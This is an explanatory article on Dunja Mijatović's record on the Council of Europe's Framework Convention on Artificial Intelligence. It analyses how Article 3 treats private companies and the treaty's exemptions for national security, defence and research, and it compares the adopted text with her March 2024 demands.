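# Dunja Mijatović on the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

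## Her office, the negotiations and her public record on the treaty

Dunja Mijatović, a specialist in human rights and media law from Bosnia and Herzegovina, was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2024. In that time, the organisation went from first discussing a law on artificial intelligence to finishing the draft of a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It is the first international treaty on AI that legally binds the states that join it. Mijatović commented on the Convention as an independent Council of Europe official but did not negotiate it. On 13 March 2024, as the talks were ending, she published a brief statement of what it should contain.

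The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its central achievement is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds every member state and is enforced by the European Court of Human Rights. The governments act through the Committee of Ministers, which adopts new treaties after the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, gives an opinion on each draft. The Assembly also elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term.

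### The Commissioner's mandate

The Commissioner is independent of governments but cannot rule on individual complaints or order a state to change its laws. The office works through visits, published reports and open letters, and through any pressure these create. According to the Council of Europe's *Annual Activity Report 2023* (2024), Mijatović or her staff visited ten countries that year. She also spoke at a European Court of Human Rights hearing on climate change and sent the Committee of Ministers two submissions about judgments that Bosnia and Herzegovina and Georgia had not fully carried out. Her office had 27 permanent posts and a budget of about €3.9 million, or 1.5% of the organisation's ordinary budget. AI was one of nineteen themes in the report, alongside the war in Ukraine, migration and media freedom, which may partly explain why her remarks on the treaty are few and short.

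The Commissioner's duty to support national human rights structures is the part of the mandate that matters most for Mijatović's work on AI. This is her collective term for national human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsman offices, the public bodies that watch over rights in each country. She consulted them before writing her main recommendation on AI in 2023. Their two European networks, ENNHRI for the human rights institutions and EQUINET for the equality bodies, had observer seats in the treaty talks.

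Her standing in those talks was also limited. The members of the negotiating committee were governments. Under the usual terms of such committees, the Commissioner's office may send a representative to meetings, who has no vote.

### How the Convention came about

The work began in September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In April 2021 CAHAI had 129 representatives, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021). They came from the 47 member states at the time (including Russia), six observer states, 24 Council of Europe bodies, nine international organisations and 26 internet companies, among others. CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020, and Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) turned much of it into a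 primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*.

A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over from CAHAI on 1 January 2022 and had to write the treaty whose idea CAHAI had explored (Council of Europe, 2021). That year, CAI set up a drafting group to prepare the text (Council of Europe, 2022). The Council of Europe later set 30 April 2024 as the deadline for the draft. It also ordered a separate, legally non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, called HUDERIA, to support the treaty.

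Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the negotiating parties as all 46 Council of Europe member states, the European Union and eleven other states. Five of the eleven were observers at the organisation: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations also took part, but not as negotiating parties. The range of parties matters to how Mijatović's demands fared, because she based her arguments on the European Convention on Human Rights, and none of the eleven non-member states is a party to it.

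CAI finished the draft at its last negotiating session, held from 11 to 14 March 2024, about six weeks ahead of the deadline. Mijatović's term ended on 31 March. The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion in April, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. CDNET, a steering committee on new digital technologies, has since replaced CAI, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

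### Signatures and legal status

As of December 2026, the Convention is not in force. A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but it accepts the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the Convention takes effect on the first day of the following month.

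On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), one ratification and no date of entry into force. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the waiting period would have delayed the treaty's start until 1 February 2027. Until it enters into force, signatories do not have to carry out its provisions, though a general rule of treaty law forbids them to defeat its purpose.

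Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day: Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Finextra's *Governments sign up to Council of Europe AI framework convention* reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then became the first party to ratify, twenty months after signing, at a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

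No EU country has signed the Convention in its own name. The EU joined on its own behalf and declared that, within its powers, the Convention will apply wherever the EU treaties apply. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, most recently Albania in June 2026, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from member states. Those three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU.

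Five states outside the Council of Europe have signed the treaty: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other six non-member states that negotiated the text have not yet signed it.

### Her record from 2018 to January 2024

In 2018, her first year in office, Mijatović published an opinion article on AI and a Human Rights Comment titled *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. Human Rights Comments are short position papers that her office uses for thematic issues. CAHAI did not exist yet, so both pieces belong to her work on AI in general rather than the treaty.

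Her first full set of proposals followed in May 2019: *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights*. This was a recommendation to the member states, again from before CAHAI, and it gave them practical guidance on preventing or reducing the harm that AI systems can do to people's rights. Three of the ten steps concerned the rights she thought most exposed, which were equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and a group made up of free expression, free assembly and the right to work. The other seven concerned what governments should do:

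- assess the effects of an AI system on human rights before they buy, build or use it;
- make sure that private companies observe human rights standards;
- give people information about AI systems and make those systems transparent;
- consult the public;
- promote understanding of AI;
- set up independent oversight;
- provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed.

Several of these steps reappear five years later as demands on the treaty, among them protection against private companies and effective remedies.

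Four years later she reviewed what the member states had done with this advice. Her review, the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), was published on 9 May 2023, while CAI was negotiating. Mijatović prepared it with two outside researchers, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, and in March 2023 she discussed the subject with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures. She found some progress and a good deal of inconsistency. In 2022 the Netherlands had become the first member state to require public institutions to carry out a human rights impact assessment, a structured check of how a system may affect people's rights, before they use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. It also required them to publish the results. Elsewhere most such assessments were voluntary for companies, or covered only certain industries or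 rights. A Swedish study she cited found that public authorities knew of the risk of discrimination but did not examine it systematically when they introduced AI.

She identified three problems. Governments applied human rights standards sector by sector, which left gaps. The public had little clear information about AI, partly because companies' intellectual property rights hindered disclosure. Private firms drove most of the development, so public authorities reacted to AI only after it was built and lost the chance to steer its design. She thought these problems stemmed from a mistaken belief among senior policymakers that AI is too technical for people to control or regulate effectively.

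*Human rights by design* refers only briefly to the negotiations on the draft treaty. Mijatović welcomed the part that ENNHRI and EQUINET were playing in CAI and noted the committee's work on a method of impact assessment. Member states had been slow to pass laws against abuses by private AI developers, and she suspected that some were waiting for the Council of Europe and the EU to finish their negotiations. She argued that the talks did not lessen the duties the states already had. On this view, a treaty on AI would spell out existing obligations and make them easier to enforce, so a weak treaty would not release European governments from any of them. The argument is strong for the 46 member states but much weaker for the United States and Japan, because the European Convention on Human Rights imposes no duties on them.

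She also objected to the habit of assessing AI against ethical principles instead of human rights law. She argued that this weakened legal accountability, because ethical frameworks are often vague, while human rights law gives states a list of binding obligations and established tests for weighing competing interests. Her argument was about AI policy in general, but it helps explain why she wanted precise legal duties in the Convention.

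In her annual report, dated 22 January 2024, she was more specific about the legal framework she wanted. She called for rules that protect people from violations by private as well as public actors. The framework should also contain clear criteria for identifying unacceptable risks, unambiguous safeguards for the right to an effective remedy, and an obligation on member states to guarantee independent oversight. She argued that regulation need not hold back growth, since in the past it had prompted new and better innovation. The passage does not name the Convention, and some of it could apply equally to national laws. But treaties commonly place obligations on member states, and in the same chapter she welcomed the part that the national bodies' networks were playing in the negotiations.

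### The statement of 13 March 2024

Mijatović published her statement on the third day of CAI's final session. In the text, which the Council of Europe posted on her website, she wrote that she had "closely followed" the negotiations and was restating her position as they reached their last stage. The body of the statement is three paragraphs long and makes five demands:

1. The Convention should place "unambiguous obligations" on the states that join it to strengthen the protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
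2. It should include a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act as well as to refrain: each state would have to put laws and rules in place that give people effective protection against every kind of human rights violation, whether a public body or a private company is responsible.
3. Any exemption from its scope should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.
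4. It should lay down clear criteria by which all the states that join can tell which risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are unacceptable, and ban them.
5. It should expressly safeguard the right to an effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions, in line with Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Mijatović's demands changed somewhat in the seven weeks between the January report and the March statement. The demand about exemptions and the mention of human review were new. In January she had asked for criteria to identify unacceptable risks, and in March she also asked for criteria for banning them. The March list omits independent oversight, which she had asked for in January. That may not mean she had dropped it, since she had pressed for it since 2019 and the statement links to the earlier recommendations. But assessing the Convention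 against the five March demands alone would leave independent oversight out.

The statement is unlikely to have changed much, because CAI finished the draft the next day, after more than two years of negotiation, and she had no vote. It is more useful as a standard for judging the treaty, because it sets out in a few sentences what the Council of Europe's own human rights commissioner thought the treaty needed.

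Her statement also set a standard for a text she had not yet seen in final form. The Council of Europe's *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2024* (2024), her last, covers the period to 28 March, two weeks after the draft was complete. Its AI section is one sentence, which records the statement and her hope that the treaty would deal effectively with the harms of AI. The report does not assess what CAI had agreed. Her known comments therefore concern the draft. When the ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, her successor, Michael O'Flaherty, had been in office for nearly seven weeks.

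## Whether the treaty binds companies

The Convention places no duties directly on companies. Only states and the European Union can become parties to it, so it affects companies only through the parties' laws and policies. The negotiators disagreed over how much each party must do about companies. Mijatović wanted every party to protect people from violations by companies as well as by public bodies. Under the adopted text, a party can apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take unspecified "other appropriate measures".

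### Her case for covering companies

Mijatović set out her reasoning in the second chapter of *Human rights by design*, her 2023 review for the Council of Europe. She relied on the positive obligations that states already have under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under these obligations, a state can violate a person's rights by failing to protect them from someone else, even if no official did anything wrong. For example, the state may be responsible if an employer discriminates and the law offers no protection. But the state does not have to prevent every harm. Whether it has breached its duty depends on what the authorities knew or should have known about the risk, and on whether they could reasonably have done more.

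She therefore saw no reason for governments to wait for the treaty. They already had guidance on how to carry out this duty. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect companies to check how their activities affect people's rights, and the Committee of Ministers had issued its own recommendation on the subject in 2016. By 2023, 21 of the 46 member states had national action plans on business and human rights, but few dealt with AI. Luxembourg's did, acknowledging that AI could affect several rights, but it appeared to rely on data protection law to protect them.

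She found the same reliance on data protection law in most member states, and thought it left two gaps. Authorities can fine a company that misuses personal information, which helps protect privacy but does much less for other rights. The law also does not suit AI systems that cause harm without processing personal data. For example, a delivery company might use AI to choose which districts to serve, based only on neighbourhood statistics. If the system left out the districts where an ethnic minority lives, data protection law might not help the residents.

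She also did not trust the industry to fill the gaps. AI companies had been asking for regulation since 2019, but she thought they played down human rights and were acting partly because they wanted to shape the rules. She argued that governments should consult companies without giving them undue influence, and then require them to be open about how they comply. A participant in her March 2023 discussion with national human rights structures said that "the voice of businesses is overamplified in all AI discussions" and complained that national AI strategies relied on vague ethics and self-regulation. Her point about data protection is stronger than her point about industry influence, because it follows from what data protection laws cover, whereas the chapter gives no example of a law that industry lobbying had weakened.

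When Mijatović published the review in May 2023, the latest public draft of the Convention covered both public and private actors. CAI, the negotiating committee, removed that wording in July. So when she asked in March 2024 for protection from violations by "public or private sector actors", she was taking a position on a question the negotiators had reopened.

### The negotiations over private companies

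The draft of 18 December 2023 contained three options:

- Option A applied the Convention to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private companies, each Party would take "appropriate steps" towards realising the Convention.
- Option C covered everyone but set two levels of duty. Parties would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to make public authorities comply. They would deal with the risks from private companies "progressively".

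CAI kept the positions of individual states confidential, so most countries cannot be matched to an option. The exception is the United States, whose attempt to exclude the private sector was the main cause of friction, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The same article says the talks took place mostly between the US delegation and the European Commission. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote that some states were not ready to accept equal coverage. She described the states that wanted to exclude companies as a minority, and had supported Option A.

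Before the last session, about 100 organisations and 29 individuals signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March. The signatories included Access Now, Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union, two Wikimedia chapters and the AI scholars Joanna Bryson and Sandra Wachter. The signatories demanded that the Convention cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They argued that private companies supply most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty that let states leave companies out would give those companies "a blank check".

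A similar letter went to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. As Ævarsdóttir reports, it argued that the United States should seek an exception for itself if it feared a conflict with its own law, and leave the safeguards in place for everyone else.

Mijatović made her statement eight days after the open letter and broadly agreed with its signatories. They wanted the same coverage for the public and private sectors, while she asked for a "legal and regulatory framework" in each state that effectively protects people from both. A treaty with separate rules for companies could have met her demand if those rules were binding and effective.

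Shortly before the final session, the negotiators considered letting states opt out. Under one version, the Convention would have covered companies by default. A state could have excluded them by declaration, but only under strict conditions, and would still have had to deal with the risks they posed. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this. Instead, the drafting group, which was open only to prospective Parties, agreed on a system with no default. She complained that the full committee received it too late for meaningful debate.

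### What Article 3(1) requires

The adopted article first requires each Party to apply the whole Convention to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". The treaty's Explanatory Report, an official commentary that CAI prepared alongside the text, states that this includes companies working under contract for a public authority, so a government cannot avoid the treaty by outsourcing the work. Like the rest of the article, this rule covers activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle, but only those that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

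For all other private activity, each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, which is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each Party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do this. It has two choices:

- It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private companies. These chapters contain the general duty to protect human rights, principles such as equality and transparency, and the rules on remedies and risk management.
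- It can take "other appropriate measures". The Convention does not list any, but the Explanatory Report allows "administrative and voluntary measures" and adds that new legislation is not always necessary.

Whichever it chooses, a Party may not use the article to cut back its existing human rights obligations. It must report on what it has done about both public bodies and companies within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but the article neither requires them to move towards full application nor prevents a Party from moving away from it.

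By 23 October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration about companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration.

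The EU made its declaration when it ratified the treaty in May 2026, closely following the wording proposed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Other EU laws may contribute. The practical effect on companies therefore depends heavily on the AI Act, which places many of its requirements only on systems it classes as high-risk.

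Switzerland signed in March 2025 and has not yet declared its choice. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, describes the Swiss government's view that the Convention covers mainly state actors. The justice ministry has until the end of 2026 to prepare the next step towards putting the Convention into Swiss law. An official advisory board discussed implementation in February 2026 and focused on voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Mijatović considered measures of this kind too weak to rely on.

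### One hiring algorithm, three employers

Mijatović's 2023 review lists the use of AI in recruitment as a risk to human rights. Suppose three employers use the same program to rank job applicants. The program has learned from past hiring decisions to give low scores to people with career breaks, so it rejects many qualified mothers. Suppose also that the Convention is in force for each country involved.

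The first employer is an education ministry. Its government must apply the whole Convention, whatever it has declared about companies. It must have measures to ensure that the program respects equality and to identify and reduce its risks, with testing before first use where appropriate. A rejected applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and complain to a competent authority. All this still applies if the ministry pays a recruitment firm to run the program. Mijatović went further than the Convention, arguing that public authorities should not buy a system if the developer withholds the information they need to assess its effects on human rights.

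The second is a private company in Norway. The Convention does not bind the company, but Norway has promised to apply the same obligations to private actors. Norway must therefore have laws or other measures that give the applicant comparable protection, including information and a way to complain. In an EU country, that protection would come mainly from the AI Act, which lists recruitment among its high-risk areas. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. That might cover a program that sorts application files into folders, but probably not one that ranks the applicants.

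The third is a private company in Ukraine. Ukraine must address the risk of discrimination, but the Convention does not require it to give this applicant the specific information or complaint procedure that she would have at the ministry. Ukraine could pass a strict law, issue guidance to employers or encourage an industry code. The applicant could still use any national law against discrimination, and Ukraine still has positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. Data protection law might also help, since the program processes her CV, but as Mijatović pointed out, such laws are of limited use against harms other than privacy violations.

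So the applicant may have similar rights under national law in all three cases, but the AI treaty adds more to those rights in some cases than in others.

### Objections to the compromise

According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Parliamentary Assembly noted in its April 2024 opinion that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and called on member states to apply its obligations in full to private actors when they ratified it. In her draft opinion, Ævarsdóttir called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and noted that the treaty text departed from the positions of the Assembly, CAHAI and Mijatović, and from the principle that states must protect people against abuses by private actors.

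Even so, Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on this point, because she thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic. She saw the reporting duty as partial compensation, and hoped that reports and peer pressure would lead states to do more over time. The Committee of Ministers then adopted Article 3(1) in essentially the same form as in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which it had sent to the Assembly.

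ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, told CAI's closing session that the separate treatment of companies created "an important protection gap", and the European Data Protection Supervisor had warned days earlier against limiting the treaty to public authorities. After the adoption in May, the children's rights organisation 5Rights, which had been an observer in the talks, welcomed the recognition of children's rights. But its *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* (2024) called the treatment of companies a "clear failure" and joined the call for declarations of full application. Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) also called for such declarations. The Forum was particularly concerned that the phrase "appropriate measures" is vague enough to allow weak measures,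 and it cited social media as an example of what happens when governments leave an important technology to private interests.

### Arguments for the compromise

One argument for the compromise is that flexibility kept non-European states in the treaty. Ævarsdóttir accepted much of this. She thought a global treaty was worth having and that general wording would help countries with different legal systems to join. The United States and four other non-member states have signed, which gives the argument some support. But none of the five has ratified the treaty or declared what it will do about companies, so it is too early to say what the concession achieved.

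The argument also does not explain why the flexibility had to take this form. An opt-out would have let the United States exclude its companies while covering companies elsewhere by default. States could not use individual reservations, the usual way to exempt themselves from part of a treaty, because the Convention bans almost all of them. Governments may have found it easier to accept a choice between two methods than to announce that they were excluding companies. But the adopted system gives the same choice to European states that already have positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. Ukraine has used it, and the Swiss discussions suggest that Switzerland may do something similar.

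The other argument, that the treaty does not exclude private companies at all, is legally correct. "Shall address" is a binding duty, and according to the Explanatory Report a Party must take measures and cannot merely acknowledge the risks. The treaty reaches companies through the duties of states, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does. The open letter's "blank check" was a warning about a possible outcome and would overstate what the final text allows. 5Rights went too far when it wrote that states can decide whether to exclude private actors from the treaty's scope.

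The two choices in Article 3(1) may differ less than they seem to. A Party that applies the treaty's principles to companies can do so in a way that suits its own legal system, so Norway also has a good deal of freedom. A state that chooses other measures could pass stronger laws than Norway's. The clearest difference is in the chapters on remedies and risk management, which contain more specific duties, such as providing a way to complain.

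Mijatović got a positive obligation covering companies, but it is weaker than the one she asked for because the Convention leaves room for a Party to rely on voluntary measures. It is untested whether these would be enough on their own. The Conference of the Parties, which will review how the treaty is working, would consider that question, but its recommendations will not be binding. If a European state does too little, a person harmed by a company may still have a case against that state at the European Court of Human Rights, an option that people in the United States or Japan lack.

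## Exemptions for national security, defence and research

Mijatović wanted any exemption from the treaty's scope to be "based on law and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". She did not mention national security, defence or research in her statement, although the negotiators were discussing exclusions for all three. She asked for conditions on exemptions rather than a treaty without any, which is compatible with the demand in the open letter of 5 March that negotiators reject "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. The adopted text excludes defence entirely, makes the treaty optional for national security and leaves out most research on unreleased systems.

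### The necessity and proportionality test

Her wording comes from the European Convention on Human Rights. Some rights in that treaty, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no exceptions. Others, including private life (Article 8), free expression (Article 10) and free assembly (Article 11), allow governments to impose limits for certain listed reasons, one of which is national security. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, sets out the four questions that the European Court of Human Rights asks about privacy and free expression:

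1. Has the state interfered with a protected right?
2. Does the interference have a basis in law? The law must be clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may act against them.
3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security?
4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? Here the Court also considers proportionality, meaning whether the measure goes further than its aim justifies.

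If the state has interfered with the right and fails any of the other three steps, it has violated the right. Babická and Giacomin (2024) point out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the Court leaves governments some discretion, and that the amount has varied in terrorism cases.

The Court applies this test to things that states do to people, such as tapping a phone. Mijatović applied it to exemptions from a treaty but did not explain how that would work. She probably meant that a government could leave an activity outside the Convention only as far as necessary, and would have to justify it. A government does not have to give that justification under a clause that removes a whole field from the Convention.

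### How she applied the test to security services

Two of her texts from 2023 show how strictly she read the test. Neither mentions the Convention, so they are evidence of her general view of surveillance, not of how she wanted the treaty to deal with it.

The first is the Council of Europe's *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*, a comment she published on 27 January 2023. It concerns Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, read everything on it and switch on its microphone and camera. Journalists had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets, many of them belonging to reporters, human rights defenders and opposition leaders. Mijatović accepted that sophisticated surveillance may sometimes be necessary to protect national security. She then took the test in order:

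- **Basis in law.** A surveillance law must specify the offences, activities and people it covers, limit how long the surveillance lasts and provide for the destruction of the data. Pegasus exposes the target's whole phone and everyone in contact with it, so she found it "virtually unimaginable" that its use could meet this standard.
- **Legitimate aim.** She saw little evidence of crimes that the spyware had prevented and many signs of political spying, mostly with national security as a pretext.
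- **Necessity and proportionality.** On her reading of the case law, secret surveillance needs an aggravated threat and proof that ordinary methods have failed. She found it hard to imagine a case in which Pegasus would be proportionate.

She called for a strict moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of such tools until states had proper laws. Her point about the law is the strongest, because it depends on how the software works. Her other two points rest partly on the fact that governments had disclosed little about the threats they were using Pegasus against. This made her suspicious, but it does not show that every use was unjustified.

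The second text relates more closely to AI. In *Encryption in the age of surveillance*, a video address to a meeting of digital rights campaigners on 26 September, Mijatović (2023) complained that talk of terrorism and national security dominated public debate and that human rights were being "securitised". She wanted strict legal rules and close democratic oversight for automated tools that monitor private messages. She acknowledged that such tools can help fight grave crimes, but warned that governments may find other uses for them once they are in place. She argued that neither states nor companies should have general access to what people write to each other. EDRi, the network that organised the meeting, presents this in its *Event summary* as a response to a proposed EU law against online child sexual abuse.

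### What Article 3(2) to (4) leaves out

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption comes "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. A Party may still choose to apply the treaty to its security services, though Jurić thinks this is unrealistic. The Convention does not define national security, and its meaning varies by country.

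According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies, but only for work related to national security. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty still applies to the civilian uses. It also applies to ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

The Explanatory Report also contains a version of Mijatović's test. Under this version, security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. Where a state's existing treaties require it, the measures must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, and it applies the test to the security measure, whereas Mijatović wanted the exemption to meet it.

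**Research and development.** Article 3(3) excludes work on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would probably not cover a laboratory that tests face recognition on computer-generated faces, but it probably would if the laboratory tested the system on passengers at a railway station. According to the Explanatory Report, systems that reach users must in principle comply with the treaty, and so must their design and development.

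Babická and Giacomin, who work for the International Commission of Jurists, object that this rules out an early check and could produce systems that violate human rights by design. The qualifications partly address this objection, but developers may find it expensive to correct a basic design choice just before release. Mijatović also complained in her 2023 review that authorities tended to react to AI only after companies had built it.

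**National defence.** Article 3(4) excludes national defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. The Explanatory Report adds only that international law still covers military AI. Babická and Giacomin argue that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to defence too, because it has an article on what states may do in wartime. They also point out that military technology is often put to civilian use later.

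The research exclusion comes closest of the three to what Mijatović asked for, because it depends on whether an activity could affect people's rights. The defence exclusion is the furthest from her request.

### Changes since the December draft

The draft of 18 December 2023 still contained several versions of the exclusions for security and research. The final text is close to some of them, with important changes in wording.

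| Subject | December 2023 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Two versions made the treaty optional for protecting "essential" security interests, if the activities complied with international law. A third preserved each Party's power to take the measures it judged necessary. A fourth let Parties restrict the treaty's application where activities were necessary to protect essential interests. | The treaty is optional for activities "related to" protecting security interests, "with the understanding that" they comply with international law. |
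| Research | Two versions excluded research unless it could interfere with rights. A third kept research in but protected work that complied with national law. | The treaty excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. |
| Defence | The treaty would not apply to AI "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". | The treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence". |

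In the national security exemption, the negotiators dropped the word "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". The earlier wording made it easier to argue that a government lost the exemption when its security service broke human rights law, so that the Convention applied. Jurić reads the new phrase as only a reminder that other human rights treaties still apply.

The fourth version was the closest to Mijatović's position, because it made necessity a condition. In April 2024 Ævarsdóttir, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, proposed a similar amendment. It would have let a Party restrict the treaty's application only where activities were necessary to protect national security or defence, and deleted the separate defence exclusion. The ministers kept both clauses as CAI had written them.

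### A security service looks for a journalist's source

If a newspaper published a classified document, the country's security service might obtain the call records and locations of forty journalists and use an AI system to rank officials by how likely they are to be the source. In her annual report for 2023, Mijatović listed illegal surveillance among the reprisals that journalists and human rights defenders face in many European countries.

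Under her test, the service has clearly interfered with the journalists' privacy and with free expression, since sources may stop talking to reporters if the state can identify them. A law must also allow this kind of analysis and specify who may be targeted, for how long and under whose supervision. A general power to gather intelligence would probably be too vague. The aim would be legitimate if the document revealed the names of undercover agents, but not if it merely embarrassed a minister. Even with a legitimate aim, the service would have to explain why it needed the records of forty journalists and could not start with its own list of people who had opened the document.

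Under the Convention's simpler test, a government need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting national security. If the document named agents, the activity meets that test, and the government has no duty under the Convention to assess the system's risks, to give the journalists a way to complain or to have an independent body check that it complies with the treaty. If the leak was only embarrassing, the exclusion should not apply. But the government makes that judgement first, and the Convention does not require anyone outside the government to approve it.

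In a Council of Europe member state, the journalists keep their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 21 of the AI treaty confirms that the treaty does not reduce existing rights. The journalists could go to the national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Because people rarely know that a security service is watching them, the Court sometimes accepts a case without proof of surveillance. It first considers whether the law could affect the applicant and what remedies exist in their country. It also expects independent oversight of security services. By 2024 the Court had not ruled on AI in national security, but Jurić sees no reason why its existing approach would not work.

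These journalists mainly lose preventive protection. The Convention's rules on risk would have required the government to look for problems before and during the system's use. The Strasbourg court can require better laws, but usually only after someone has brought a case, which can take years.

The loss is greater outside Europe. The five non-member states that have signed the treaty are all parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that also protects privacy and free expression, so human rights law still applies to their security services. But the UN committee that supervises the Covenant cannot issue binding judgments, and Israel, Japan and the United States do not let individuals complain to it. Journalists there would depend mostly on national law.

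### The case against a blanket exemption

This difference between European and other states is central to *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), by CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations. CINGO argued that human rights treaties already treat national security as a possible reason for limiting a right, so a new treaty did not need to exclude it from its scope. It also warned that countries outside Europe would not be bound by European standards unless the AI treaty included them. CINGO proposed that the treaty either not mention national security and let national courts weigh it under existing law, or name it as a ground for limits that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The second option is nearly the same as Mijatović's demand.

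Other critics worried more about how governments would use the exemption. Babická and Giacomin expected some states to invoke national security to avoid their obligations, and noted that campaigners and UN experts had already documented this in connection with AI. The law professor Douwe Korff wrote in a legal opinion for ECNL, a civil society group that represented CINGO in the talks, that AI arguably threatens rights most in security, defence and cross-border policing. AlgorithmWatch expected both the Convention and the EU's AI Act to let security uses of AI "continue to fly under the radar".

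The critics are right that the exemption is broad, but "blanket" can mislead. It removes the Convention's duties without making unlawful surveillance lawful.

### The governments' reasons

The best evidence of the governments' reasons comes from official explanations and the parallel talks on the AI Act. One reason is competence, since EU countries regard national security as their own responsibility and the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence. This explains the defence clause better than the security clause, because the Strasbourg court has ruled on national security many times.

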